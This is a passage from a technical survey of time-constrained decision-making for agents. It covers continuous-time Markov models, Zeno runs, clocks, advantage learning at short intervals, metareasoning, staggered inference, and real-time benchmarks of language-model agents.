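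This requires step durations to be exponentially distributed. The steps in the earlier example last 0.65 seconds on average, and replacing them with exponential steps of the same average would give the agent a 54 percent chance of meeting the deadline instead of the correct 37 percent.

Uniformisation also needs care when an agent chooses the actions, because an agent that notices the added events can use them to estimate the time. *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions* (2015) points out that an agent without a clock can estimate the time from the number of steps and the average wait per step. At two events per second, the fifth event comes after 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds. At 200 events per second, the 500th event has the same average time, but a standard deviation of only 0.11 seconds.

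The algorithm in that paper uses this to calculate how likely an agent with a clock is to reach a goal before a deadline. It finds a lower bound from agents that can only count events, and an upper bound from imaginary agents that know how many events will occur before the deadline. As the event rate rises, both bounds approach the correct value.

According to *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012), uniformisation does not affect the probability of meeting a deadline if the agent bases its choices on the current state and the total elapsed time. Some other types of agent gain or lose information through uniformisation. An agent that has no clock but remembers which states it has passed through can learn something about the elapsed time if those states differ in average duration. For example, three steps on a busy processor have probably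 taken longer than three on an idle one. *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (2010) notes that in such models the path contains more information about the remaining time than the number of steps does. After uniformisation, every event takes equally long on average, so only the number of events matters. The added events act as a clock, which an embedded agent has only if some physical process produces those events.

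### Infinitely many steps before the deadline

Continuous time also allows infinitely many steps within a finite period, which steps of fixed length do not. Suppose a planner revises its plan after one second, then after another half second, another quarter, and so on. The total never reaches two seconds, however many revisions it makes. In a model that follows the planner step by step, the wagon due at 2.5 seconds never arrives. The model then meets the requirement that no forbidden wagon gets through, but only because it never reaches the time when the wagon is due.

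*Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect* (2011) defines a Zeno run as an infinite sequence of transitions whose delays $\delta_0, \delta_1, \ldots$ have a finite total:

$$\sum_{i \geq 0} \delta_i \leq c \quad \text{for some number } c.$$

Deciding whether a timed automaton has such a run is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. *Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (2022) says that analysts traditionally ignore these runs as unrealistic. A search for a good strategy has to exclude them explicitly, or it may return a strategy that wins by preventing time from passing. Larsen and Zimmermann state that a strategy avoids this only if time grows without limit in every run it allows.

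### Clocks as parts of the world

A modeller can represent time with a variable $t$, but an embedded agent has no access to that variable. To track time, the agent must contain a physical process that serves as a clock or observe one outside itself.

Robu, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time with Minimal Clocks*, suggest that clocks in general consist of a part that produces ticks and a part that counts them. They study only the counter, and assume that a regular tick reaches it from outside. The counter's memory then limits what it can measure. If $t^n$ stands for the effect of $n$ ticks, a deterministic clock with finitely many states must eventually satisfy

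$$t^k = t^{k+\ell}$$

for some $k$ and $\ell$, because it runs out of new states. From then on it stands still, if $\ell = 1$, or repeats a cycle of $\ell$ states. To recognise a deadline of 2.5 seconds from ticks of 0.1 seconds, such a counter needs 26 states, for the counts from 0 to 25. Five bits of memory are enough for this, while a four-bit counter would return to zero after 1.6 seconds.

Robu and colleagues are interested in simple organisms, so they look for the best clocks that have very few states and may change state at random. They find two opposite types. One oscillates, which distinguishes neighbouring moments. A one-bit clock of this type shows whether the number of ticks is odd or even, but not whether it is early or late. The other type decays, which gives a rough indication of the time over a long period. For example, if a bit starts at 1 and has a 5 percent chance at each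 tick of changing permanently to 0, the probability that it is 0 is 23 percent after 5 ticks and 72 percent after 25.

An agent that counts its own steps can't use the count to detect that its processor has slowed down, because the count slows down too. The same is true of a language model that counts its own tokens. If the environment slows every part of the agent by the same factor, the agent can notice only by comparing itself with something that has not slowed down.

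Observing an outside clock solves this if the agent looks often enough. Burgess (2016), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (III)*, treats an agent's repeated sampling of the world as a clock in its own right, and says the samples should come at least twice as fast as the changes the agent is following. If the gate agent looks at a wall clock only at the end of each step, it may discover up to 0.9 seconds late that a deadline has passed.

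### Actions as a clock

*Stepping down from mere appearance* (Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn, 2023) describes an agent that can order its experience without a central clock. The agent has actuators that act on the world, sensors that respond to it, and a learning machine.

1. An actuator changes state, which affects both the world and the learning machine.
2. The learning machine simulates the sensation it expects to follow.
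3. The agent compares the simulated sensation with what the sensor actually records.
4. If they differ, the agent adjusts the learning machine before its next action.

To make the comparison, the agent has to match each sensor record to the corresponding action. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that this matching puts the sensor records in temporal order, so the agent's own actions serve as a clock. They add that the agent could match its records just as well if it acted at random times, as measured by an outside clock.

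That is plausible for learning which sensation follows which action, but such an agent can only order and count its actions, not measure durations. If its actions come at random intervals, ten of them may take one second or one minute, so it cannot tell how much of a 2.5-second deadline remains. Shrapnel and colleagues offer the design as a toy model to support a philosophical claim about how agents come to represent time, and they report no experiment with it. They describe an ordinary clock much as Robu and colleagues do, as an oscillator with a counter of its cycles. An agent that has to meet deadlines would need such a clock.

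### A physical limit on steps per second

Physics limits how fast any clock can tick and how fast any agent can compute. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a bound for an isolated quantum system whose average energy is $E$ above the lowest energy it can have. Such a system needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to reach a state that a measurement can distinguish from its present state with certainty, where $h$ is Planck's constant, about $6.63 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. The number of such changes per second is therefore at most

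$$\frac{4E}{h} = \frac{4 \times 1\ \text{J}}{6.63 \times 10^{-34}\ \text{J s}} \approx 6 \times 10^{33} \ \text{per second}$$

for a system with one joule. This is the rate for switching back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of states that are all distinguishable from one another, the limit is half as high.

The bound rules out Zeno runs in which each step is a distinguishable change, because a system with finite energy can make only finitely many such changes in a finite time. The limit is also higher for the environment as a whole than for any agent inside it, because the agent has only part of the environment's energy.

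But the bound is almost no help in estimating how fast a real agent is. An agent that performs one step per microsecond is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ times slower than the one-joule limit, so doubling its energy would not in itself make it any faster. The formula uses the energy the system contains, not the energy it uses per second, so one cannot simply substitute a processor's power consumption. A change of state also need not be a useful step of computation, as the random motion of atoms in a warm stone shows. Finally, the bound does not cover how many steps a decision takes or how far signals have to travel, both of which affect decision latency.

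### When each action matters too little

An agent that acts very often has a different problem from the slow agents discussed so far, because each of its actions has hardly any effect. Tallec and colleagues show that standard Q-learning fails in this setting. It fails even though a shorter interval can in principle only help, since an agent that acts every 10 milliseconds can repeat each action ten times and so do anything that an agent acting every 100 milliseconds can do.

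Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ for one step and following the agent's policy afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from following the policy from the start. If an action lasts $\delta$ seconds, it earns a reward of $r(s,a)\,\delta$ and moves the state by about $F(s,a)\,\delta$, where $F$ is the rate at which the state changes. The next state $s'$ is therefore close to $s$, and $V(s')$ differs from $V(s)$ by an amount of order $\delta$. This gives

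$$Q_\delta(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta + \gamma^{\delta}\,V_\delta(s') = V_\delta(s) + O(\delta),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per second and $O(\delta)$ stands for terms that shrink in proportion to $\delta$. As $\delta$ approaches zero, every action in a state has the same $Q$, and $Q$ no longer indicates which is best.

Suppose one action is better than another by 2 units of reward per second. Their $Q$ values differ by 0.2 at an interval of 0.1 seconds, and by 0.002 at an interval of 0.001 seconds. If the agent's estimates are typically wrong by 0.05, it can usually rank the actions correctly at the longer interval, but its ranking is little better than chance at the shorter one.

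Leemon Baird identified this problem in 1994 and proposed learning a rescaled advantage instead:

$$A_\delta(s,a) = \frac{Q_\delta(s,a) - V_\delta(s)}{\delta}$$

In the example, the two advantages differ by 2 at every interval. Tallec and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for neural networks, Deep Advantage Updating, which learns $V$ and $A$ separately. They found that other parts of the learning process have to change with the interval.

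- **Discounting.** A factor of 0.99 per step makes an agent look about 100 steps ahead. That is 5 seconds at an interval of 0.05 seconds, but only 0.1 seconds at an interval of 0.001. The factor per step has to be $\gamma^\delta$ to keep the horizon constant in seconds.
- **Exploration.** Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. At very short intervals these actions average out, much as a thousand random pushes to the left and right in one second barely move a heavy arm. Random disturbances that persist for some time avoid this.
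- **Learning rates.** The size of each adjustment to the network has to be proportional to $\delta$. If it shrinks faster than $\delta$, the network stops learning in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the network's parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

Tallec and colleagues compared their algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, with DDPG, a standard method related to Q-learning for continuous actions, on simulated control tasks. Deep Advantage Updating was fairly robust to the interval between steps on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". DDPG performed worse at short intervals on the ant and a running "cheetah", and more erratically on the pendulum. Deep Advantage Updating was not clearly robust on the cheetah, and the results for balancing a pole on a cart were too noisy to interpret.

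The proof assumes that value changes smoothly with the state. This is not true at the gate, where one step of "open" can let a forbidden wagon through, however short the step is. Tallec and colleagues acknowledge that an action's advantage does not shrink with $\delta$ at such boundaries.

### Later work on short intervals

Rescaling by $\delta$ can be the wrong correction for agents that learn the whole probability distribution of the total reward and not only its average. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) shows that in environments with random disturbances, the distributions for different actions also become identical as the interval shrinks, but can do so at the slower rate of $\sqrt{\delta}$. An interval 100 times shorter then makes the averages 100 times closer but the distributions only 10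 times closer, so the two need different corrections. The paper defines a distributional version of the advantage, called the superiority. In simulated option trading, the paper's algorithm continued to improve its policy at high frequencies more reliably than existing methods did.

Continuous-time learning theory often averages over a policy's random choices at every instant, but a computer can draw a new action only at separate moments. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this difference introduces a bias that depends on how often the computer draws an action.

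*PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) shows that an agent can benefit from acting more often than it did in its training data. Neither ordinary Q-learning nor a continuous-time version kept a system balanced for 10 seconds when the agents acted only as often as the training data had been sampled. Without further training, the continuous-time policy then kept its balance in every trial when it acted every 0.02 or 0.002 seconds, with average tilts of about 3 and 1.5 degrees respectively. The ordinary policy still fell after about 1.3 seconds on average.

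Guarantees about learning can also weaken as the interval between decisions shrinks. These guarantees often bound regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy, and many of the bounds grow with the number of decisions in each trial. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) cites a bound with a factor of $H^4$, where $H$ is that number. Halving the interval doubles $H$ and makes the bound 16 times larger, even though the trial lasts just as long.

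Blanchet and colleagues prove a bound that does not grow in this way, under several smoothness conditions. After $k$ trials, the loss per decision is of order $\delta/k$. A trial of $T$ seconds contains $T/\delta$ decisions, so the interval $\delta$ cancels out and the loss per trial is of order $T/k$. The total loss over $K$ trials grows only as the logarithm of $K$. However, the bound includes a constant that can grow exponentially with $T$, and they show that no bound for the same general class of problems can avoid this.

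Their result concerns how much an agent loses while it learns, not how much it has to compute. The number of observations and the amount of computation can still grow as the interval shrinks. An agent that acts ten times as often must make ten times as many decisions per second, and if it finishes each one before starting the next, it has a tenth of the time for each.

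## Deliberation while the environment changes

Taking time over a decision causes two problems for an agent. The first is that the environment may have changed by the time the agent acts. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests AI agents in games that keep running, measures this delay as the age of an action, which is its decision latency including any scheduling delay. The second is that a default action runs in the meantime, because the previous control stays active until the agent responds. For example, a program that takes a second to decide how to steer a car into a bend steers for where the car was a second ago, and the car has gone straight on during that second.

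### A state that flips

Suppose an environment has two states, and the agent's action is right if it matches the current one. At each environment step the state flips with probability 0.05. The agent observes the state indistinctly and improves its answer by thinking. After *k* agent steps, the answer is right for the moment of observation with probability

$$1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.7^k.$$

With no thinking, the agent has a 50 percent chance of being right. Each step of thinking removes 30 percent of the remaining chance of error, so the chance of being right rises to 65 percent after one step and 88 percent after four.

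The state may flip while the agent thinks. After *n* environment steps it is the same as at the start with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9^n$, since each step shrinks the lead over one half by a factor of $1 - 2 \cdot 0.05 = 0.9$. If the speed ratio is *r*, then *k* agent steps take *rk* environment steps. The action is right if the answer was right and the state is the same, or if the answer was wrong and the state has changed. If the agent's errors are independent of the flips, the total probability is

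$$0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.7^k)\,0.9^{rk}.$$

The first factor in the product grows with *k* and the second shrinks.

| Agent steps *k* | Environment waits (*r* = 0) | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.635 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.707 | **0.610** |
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.739 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 0.880 | **0.749** | 0.570 |
| 5 | 0.916 | 0.746 | 0.551 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.669 | 0.507 |

At *r* = 1 the agent should think for four steps, and at *r* = 4 for only two. As *r* approaches 0, the model reduces to the turn-based one, and more thinking always helps. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* describes coding and most computer use as tasks whose environment is naturally static in this way.

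If *k* need not be a whole number, its best value is about $2.8 \ln(1 + 3.39/r)$. This is 4.1 agent steps at *r* = 1, 10 at *r* = 0.1 and 16 at *r* = 0.01. An agent whose processor becomes ten times faster should therefore add only about six steps of thinking and use most of the extra speed to act sooner. The best latency falls from 4.1 environment steps to 1 and then to 0.16.

### The default action in the meantime

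These figures cover only the moment when the action takes effect. Suppose instead that the score is averaged over all environment steps, and that the agent observes again as soon as it has acted. At *r* = 1, the score then depends on what the environment receives between actions.

| Agent steps *k* | Right when taken | Average if the last action stays in force | Average if the default is always wrong |
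|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.635 | **0.635** |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.696 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.739 | **0.716** | 0.246 |
| 4 | **0.749** | 0.714 | 0.187 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.701 | 0.149 |

An action that stays in force becomes more outdated as the environment changes, so the best thinking time falls from four steps to three. If the default action is always wrong, the agent should think for only one step, even though its action is then right only 63.5 percent of the time. The best thinking time therefore depends on the default action as well as the speed ratio.

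### When to stop

The rule behind these tables is to stop when the expected gain from more computation no longer exceeds the cost of the delay. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), splits the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action available to the agent. The inference-related value covers the costs of the computing itself, such as delay. The net value of some further computation is then

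$$\Delta V = \text{increase in object-related value} - \text{cost of the further computation}.$$

In the example at *r* = 1, the product $(1 - 0.7^k)\,0.9^k$ measures the action's advantage over a coin toss. The fourth step of thinking raises the first factor by 16 percent while the flips lower the second by 10 percent, so the step is worth taking. A fifth would raise the first factor by 9.5 percent, which is too little to offset the flips.

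Horvitz was interested in medicine, where the harm from delay depends on how urgent the case is and is often uncertain. A complete analysis using probability and utility theory can take exponentially long, in which case a rough method may have a higher expected value even when its answer is sure to be worse.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald called the same difference the value of computation and used it as the basis for a theory of metareasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning). Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarises a chapter of their work and lists two kinds of computation that are not worth doing, those where the time taken outweighs the gain and those whose result cannot make a difference. For example, if the railway gate in the earlier examples is jammed shut, reading a wagon's label is pointless however quickly the agent can do it.

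An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too early. The railway agent needs three steps to recognise a forbidden wagon and learns nothing useful from the first two, so each of those looks like a waste on its own. The agent has to compare stopping now with every longer period of thinking.

### Answers that improve with time

The rule is easiest to apply when a calculation always has an answer ready. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the name "anytime algorithms" for procedures with three properties:

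- The agent can suspend and resume them at almost no cost.
- They return some answer whenever the agent stops them.
- Their answers improve with time in a regular way.

A performance profile gives the utility of the answer as a function of the time spent on it. The railway agent's profile is a single jump at the third step. The profile in the two-state example has diminishing returns, meaning each step adds less than the one before. Dean and Boddy also consider profiles that rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling.

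Dean and Boddy's example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come into view from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Classification improves the longer the robot spends on an object, and several objects may be in view at once, so the robot has to divide its time among them. Dean and Boddy call this deliberation scheduling.

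Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in four seconds and object B in six. Successive seconds of thinking about A add 5, 3, 1 and 0 units of utility, and successive seconds of thinking about B add 6, 4, 2 and 0. Dean and Boddy's method for profiles with diminishing returns works backwards from the last deadline.

1. In the last two seconds only B is still on the belt, so B gets both of them, which are worth 6 and 4.
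2. In the first four seconds both objects are on the belt. Each second goes to the object for which it adds more, so A gets seconds worth 5, 3 and 1, and B gets one more, worth 2.

The total is 21. A robot that always worked on the next object to arrive would spend four seconds on A and two on B, for a total of 19. A robot that started now and always picked the object with the larger immediate gain would get 20, because it would spend early seconds on B, which could have waited until A was gone.

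Dean and Boddy's basic model assumes that objects arrive when predicted, that reactions take no time, and that the right reaction to one object does not depend on the others. In this model, delay also does no harm until the deadline, when an unfinished classification loses all its value. In the two-state example, the loss is gradual. Horvitz's formulation covers both cases, because the loss from delay can be any function of time.

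### Deciding how long to decide

Applying the rule also takes time. Deciding whether to keep thinking is itself thinking, so an agent could first ask whether that decision is worth the time it takes, and so on without end.

The two-state example shows how much this can reduce the agent's accuracy. Suppose the agent checks after every step of thinking whether to continue, and each check takes as long as the step itself. At *r* = 1, each step of thinking, with its check, then takes two environment steps. The agent does best by thinking for three steps, which makes it right with probability 0.675, whereas an agent that always thinks for four steps without checking is right with probability 0.749. Checking doesn't help here because the best number of steps is the same every time. It could help if some decisions needed much more thought than others.

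Dean and Boddy answer the regress by making the higher-level decision simple. They leave the time for deliberation scheduling out of their calculation because they consider it negligible when the robot expects only a few events. This ends the regress after one level but fails if the robot has hundreds of objects to schedule.

Horvitz includes the resources that metareasoning uses in the decision problem, and suggests preparing some of the control strategy in advance. Bounded optimality, described earlier, goes further and compares whole programs by their results, so any time a program spends deciding how long to think already lowers its score. Both approaches do some of the work before the agent starts, when it is not yet under time pressure.

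### A learned thinking time

*Finding the Time to Think* tests a version of this reply. Its agents plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the most promising moves. More simulations give better moves but take longer. A small neural network, trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, sets the search time for each situation. Running this network once takes orders of magnitude less computation than a search, so it adds almost no delay.

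In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the agent can choose a budget of one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. If it chooses *k* frames, the decision proceeds as follows.

1. The planner starts to search from the current state.
2. For the first *k* − 1 frames, the game receives moves from a reflex policy. This is the planner's own neural network used without any search, which takes about two milliseconds.
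3. On frame *k* the game receives the planned move.

The reflex moves replace a fixed default action with a reasonable one, which reduces the second problem caused by latency. The design also reduces the first, because the search simulates the same reflex moves before it considers the planned move. The search therefore plans for the state in which the move will take effect rather than the state the agent observed.

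Choosing the budget separately for each decision gave better average scores over 100 games than the best fixed budget.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Budget chosen each time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2149 | 2370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |

The planner averages the same number of simulations per frame under every budget, so the gain comes from when the agent uses its computation. In Pac-Man, the agent searched longer when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted at once when a ghost was close, seemingly because delay was more dangerous there. In Tetris, it reacted at once on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement would do, and searched longer on crowded ones, seemingly because a better move was worth more.

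The trained agents also worked on real hardware, with the game running on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At nine frames per second, their scores stayed close to those in simulation. However, the slowest of three processor types missed deadlines at the highest frame rates.

The search uses a perfect simulator of the game, which an embedded agent does not have because it is smaller than its environment. The designers also picked the possible budgets by hand, and the small network learned from many practice games, so it avoids the regress only in environments similar to those it trained in.

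### The action under way as part of the state

To plan for the state in which its next action will take effect, an agent needs a record of any action already under way. Ramstedt and Pal keep that record in the pair $(s_t, a_t)$ described earlier, which holds the environment's state and the action under way. They call the result a real-time Markov decision process, after the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. While $a_t$ acts on the environment, the agent chooses the next action, $a'_t$. The reward and the probabilities of the next state $s_{t+1}$ depend only on the pair, not on $a'_t$, which becomes the action under way at the next step.

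This model is mathematically equivalent to an older one, the decision process with a constant one-step delay. Ramstedt and Pal keep a separate name because the older model describes delays outside the agent, such as a slow connection, while theirs describes the time the agent takes to choose. An agent that finishes early gains nothing, since its action is still not applied until the next observation. The ideal step therefore lasts exactly as long as one decision.

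This may be why Soft Actor-Critic does worse in such a model. It estimates the value of each action from the reward and the state that follow it. Here the new action affects neither, so the learner needs two updates instead of one. One update connects the choice to the next action under way, and the other connects that action to its effect.

A stored record that action $a_t$ led from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ remains valid whichever next action the agent was choosing at the time, so the learner can replace that choice with the one it would make now. Ramstedt and Pal's Real-Time Actor-Critic algorithm makes this replacement and outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both real-time and turn-based tests.

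Keeping the list of pending actions in the state quickly becomes unwieldy as the delay grows. With six possible actions and a delay of ten steps, each state of the environment has about 60 million possible lists. *Finding the Time to Think* avoids the lists by treating a period of reflex moves and the planned move that follows as a single transition of a semi-Markov decision process.

### Three sources of regret

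The model of Ramstedt and Pal requires a decision at every step. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, allow any decision latency and add a default policy that acts whenever the agent has no action ready. They measure regret against an ideal policy that acts at every environment step without delay. Their bounds use three average durations:

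- $\tau_M$ is the time per environment step.
- $\tau_\theta$ is the time the agent takes to compute one action, so $\tau_\theta / \tau_M$ is its decision latency in environment steps.
- $\tau_I$ is the time between one action of the agent and the next.

Over a period of $\tau$ seconds the regret is a sum of three terms,

$$\Delta(\tau) = \Delta_{\text{learn}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{inaction}}(\tau) + \Delta_{\text{delay}}(\tau).$$

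In the worst environments, the learning term grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\tau / \tau_I}$, the square root of the number of actions. An agent that never has to hurry also incurs this loss. Since the square root grows more slowly than time, the loss per second from this term can fall towards zero.

**Inaction.** This is the loss from default actions. In the worst case it grows in proportion to

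$$\frac{\tau}{\tau_I} \cdot \frac{\tau_I - \tau_M}{\tau_M}.$$

The first factor is the number of times the agent acts, and the second is the number of default steps between consecutive actions. If the agent finishes each decision before it starts the next, $\tau_I$ cannot be shorter than $\tau_\theta$. A slow agent then loses a fixed amount per second, however well it learns.

**Delay.** This is the loss from acting on old observations. In the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

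$$\frac{\tau}{\tau_I} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - p_{\min}^{\lceil \tau_\theta / \tau_M \rceil}\Big].$$

Each state and action has a most likely next state, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest of these states' probabilities. In a deterministic environment $p_{\min}$ is 1, so the bound is zero. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.95, an action that is four steps old loses at least 19 percent of the possible reward in the worst environment, and one that is 70 steps old loses 97 percent.

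Larger neural networks take longer to compute an action, so agents that use them spend more time inactive. Riemer and colleagues ran an agent that handled one decision at a time in the game Pokémon Blue, at the original console's speed of about 60 frames per second, with "press nothing" as the default action.

| Parameters in the network | Frames per action | Share of frames under the default |
|---|---|---|
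| 1 million | 5 | 80% |
| 10 million | 8 | 88% |
| 100 million | 70 | 99% |

With a billion parameters, each action arrived 596 frames after its observation, which is about ten seconds.

These bounds describe the worst case, and many environments are easier. The inaction bound assumes that the default is always a bad choice, which is false when the default is to keep a gate safely shut. Riemer and colleagues suggest improving the default instead of avoiding it, for example by training a second, faster model to supply it. They also give a tighter version of the delay bound that counts only the changes in the environment that affect which action is best.

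The delay bound accounts only for randomness, though. The machine that factors large numbers, from an earlier example, is deterministic, so $p_{\min}$ is 1 and the bound is zero. A limited agent may still be unable to work out what the machine will print by the time its action takes effect. Zero regret from delay therefore means that some policy could act perfectly on old observations, but the agent may be unable to find or run that policy.

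### Staggered decisions

Riemer and colleagues remove inaction by running several processes at once, each of which starts at a different time and computes a whole decision on its own. In the two-state example with *r* = 1 and four steps of thinking, four processes are enough.

| Process | Observes at step | Acts at step | Observes again | Acts again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
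| C | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

From step 4 onwards, the environment receives a new action at every step, and the default action never runs again. But every action is still based on an observation that is four steps old. The number of processes determines how many decisions start per second but not how long each one takes. An assembly line can likewise finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build.

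In the example, the four processes raise the average score to 0.749, the probability that an answer that took four steps to compute is still right when the agent acts on it. A single process that thinks for four steps averages 0.714 if its last action stays in force, and 0.187 if it falls back on a default between answers and that default is always wrong. The answer was right with probability 0.880 at the moment of observation, and staggering the processes can't recover the drop from 0.880 to 0.749. A fifth process would not help, since an action already arrives at every step. The latency would fall only if several processors could share the work on one decision.

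The number of processes needed to act at every step is

$$N^* = \left\lceil \frac{\tau_\theta}{\tau_M} \right\rceil,$$

which grows in proportion to the decision latency. By this formula the network with a billion parameters needs about 600 processes.

The processes must be spaced out because, if they all started together, they would finish together and their actions would overwrite each other. Decision times vary, so Riemer and colleagues give two ways to maintain the spacing. In one, every process waits until the longest decision time seen so far has passed. This keeps the intervals regular but needs more processes, because $\tau_\theta$ in the formula is then the maximum time. The other uses the average time and needs fewer processes, but the actions are less regularly spaced, which makes learning harder.

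### Tests of staggered inference

In Pokémon Blue, staggered agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught creatures faster than agents that made one decision at a time. Learning also ran in separate processes, so it did not delay the agents' actions. Both kinds of agent made about the same progress per button press, which suggests the staggered agents gained by acting more often rather than by acting better. Their speed advantage shrank with smaller networks. The game takes up to 17 frames to respond to a button, so an agent that acts every five or eight frames misses little.

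Inaction is more harmful in Tetris, because pieces keep falling. One-at-a-time agents did no better than random play at the latencies of networks with a million parameters or more, while staggered agents did much better even at far longer latencies. To isolate the effect of timing, Riemer and colleagues trained a small network in each case and imposed the delay and inaction that a larger one would have had. The Tetris results therefore show that staggering preserves performance at long latencies, but not that a larger network would play better.

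The remaining loss differed between two Atari games. In Krull, which is fairly predictable, staggered agents surpassed human scores even with a considerable delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, agents struggled to reach human level with a delay of only three frames. This fits the delay bound, in which the loss depends on how quickly randomness makes an observation out of date.

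The agents played Pokémon and Tetris well below human level throughout. Riemer and colleagues suspect that delay would hurt more intricate, human-level play more. They also gave each process its own processor core, so the experiments do not show how well staggering works when processes compete for memory on shared hardware.

An alternative is action chunking, in which a single decision produces a sequence of actions for the coming steps. This also keeps the agent active, but the later actions in each sequence are based on even older observations. Learning is also harder because the agent has to choose among sequences. With six possible actions there are 7,776 sequences of five, and the lower bound on learning regret grows with the square root of that number.

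### Newer observations for slow decisions

*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) combines chunks with a way to make the observations they are based on less stale. It concerns robots controlled by large general-purpose models, which are too slow to compute a new chunk between movements. The robot therefore carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. This hides the latency but makes further reinforcement learning unreliable, because the outcome of a new chunk depends on movements that the model's observation does not include.

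The method adds a second, faster policy that adjusts the large model's next chunk. This policy receives the actions the robot is already committed to, which nearly restores the Markov property, much as the action under way does in Ramstedt and Pal's model. It also receives an observation made while the large model is still computing, so the final action can depend on more recent information than the large model started from. In tests on real robots, this allowed the large models to keep improving despite their latency.

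The faster policy can correct only the problems it has time to detect. If the new observation requires a completely different plan, the robot still has to wait for the large model to compute one.

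## AI agents tested in environments that do not pause

Researchers can test parts of this theory experimentally with agents built on large language models. These models write out their reasoning token by token before they act, so more reasoning takes measurably more time. In most tests, this delay doesn't affect the result because the environment pauses until the model has answered, but several recent benchmarks keep the environment running.

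### Three test clocks

*Realtime-Bench* uses the three clocks described earlier, on which the environment pauses while the model computes, advances in real time, or advances by a fixed amount for each token. On the token clock, an action takes effect after a delay of

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}\ \text{seconds.}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model generates before acting, including its reasoning, $f$ is the number of observations per second, and $B$ is the number of tokens that take up one interval between observations. The main tests use $f = 1$ and $B = 64$, so a model that writes 320 tokens acts five seconds after its observation. If each token counts as an agent step and each interval between observations as an environment step, the experimenter has set the speed ratio to 1/64.

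A paused score shows whether a model can do the task when thinking takes no time. A wall-clock score measures the whole system as a user would experience it, including the network and the provider's computers. The token clock advances only with how much the model writes, regardless of the machine's speed. The gap between a model's paused and token scores therefore measures how much its long deliberations lower its score at the chosen rate.

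The token clock can count more time than the wall clock for the same move. In the board game Gomoku, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds per move and generated 1,501 tokens on its first, repeatedly confirming the same coordinates. The move took 12.5 seconds on the wall clock and would have taken 23.5 on the token clock.

### The cost of a running clock

*Realtime-Bench* has 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. In one web task the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game it steers a moving snake to five apples. The environment produces an observation every second, with a screenshot and a list of the elements the agent can click or type into. The model returns one action at a time. If it takes longer than a second, it misses the observations in between. If it returns no valid action, it waits by default.

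Twelve models ran the test on the wall clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44 percent of tasks in its top run. At high reasoning effort, it completed 36 percent of the tasks in all three runs. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. Six other models also ran on the other two clocks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed the following percentages of tasks, with wall-clock figures from the first of three runs.

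| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70 | 34 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60 | 54 | 28 |

The fall from 70 to 14 percent is a loss of 28 tasks out of 50, far too many to be due to chance. But small differences mean little, because one task is worth two percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model designed for live conversation, scored 6, 16 and 18 percent in three runs with the same settings.

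The token-clock scores also depend on the rate $B$. The researchers chose 64 because it is roughly typical of models' text generation speed. At that rate and low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 54 percent and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 24 percent. At $B = 128$, both scored 58 percent. A token-clock ranking therefore holds only for the rate at which the researchers measured it.

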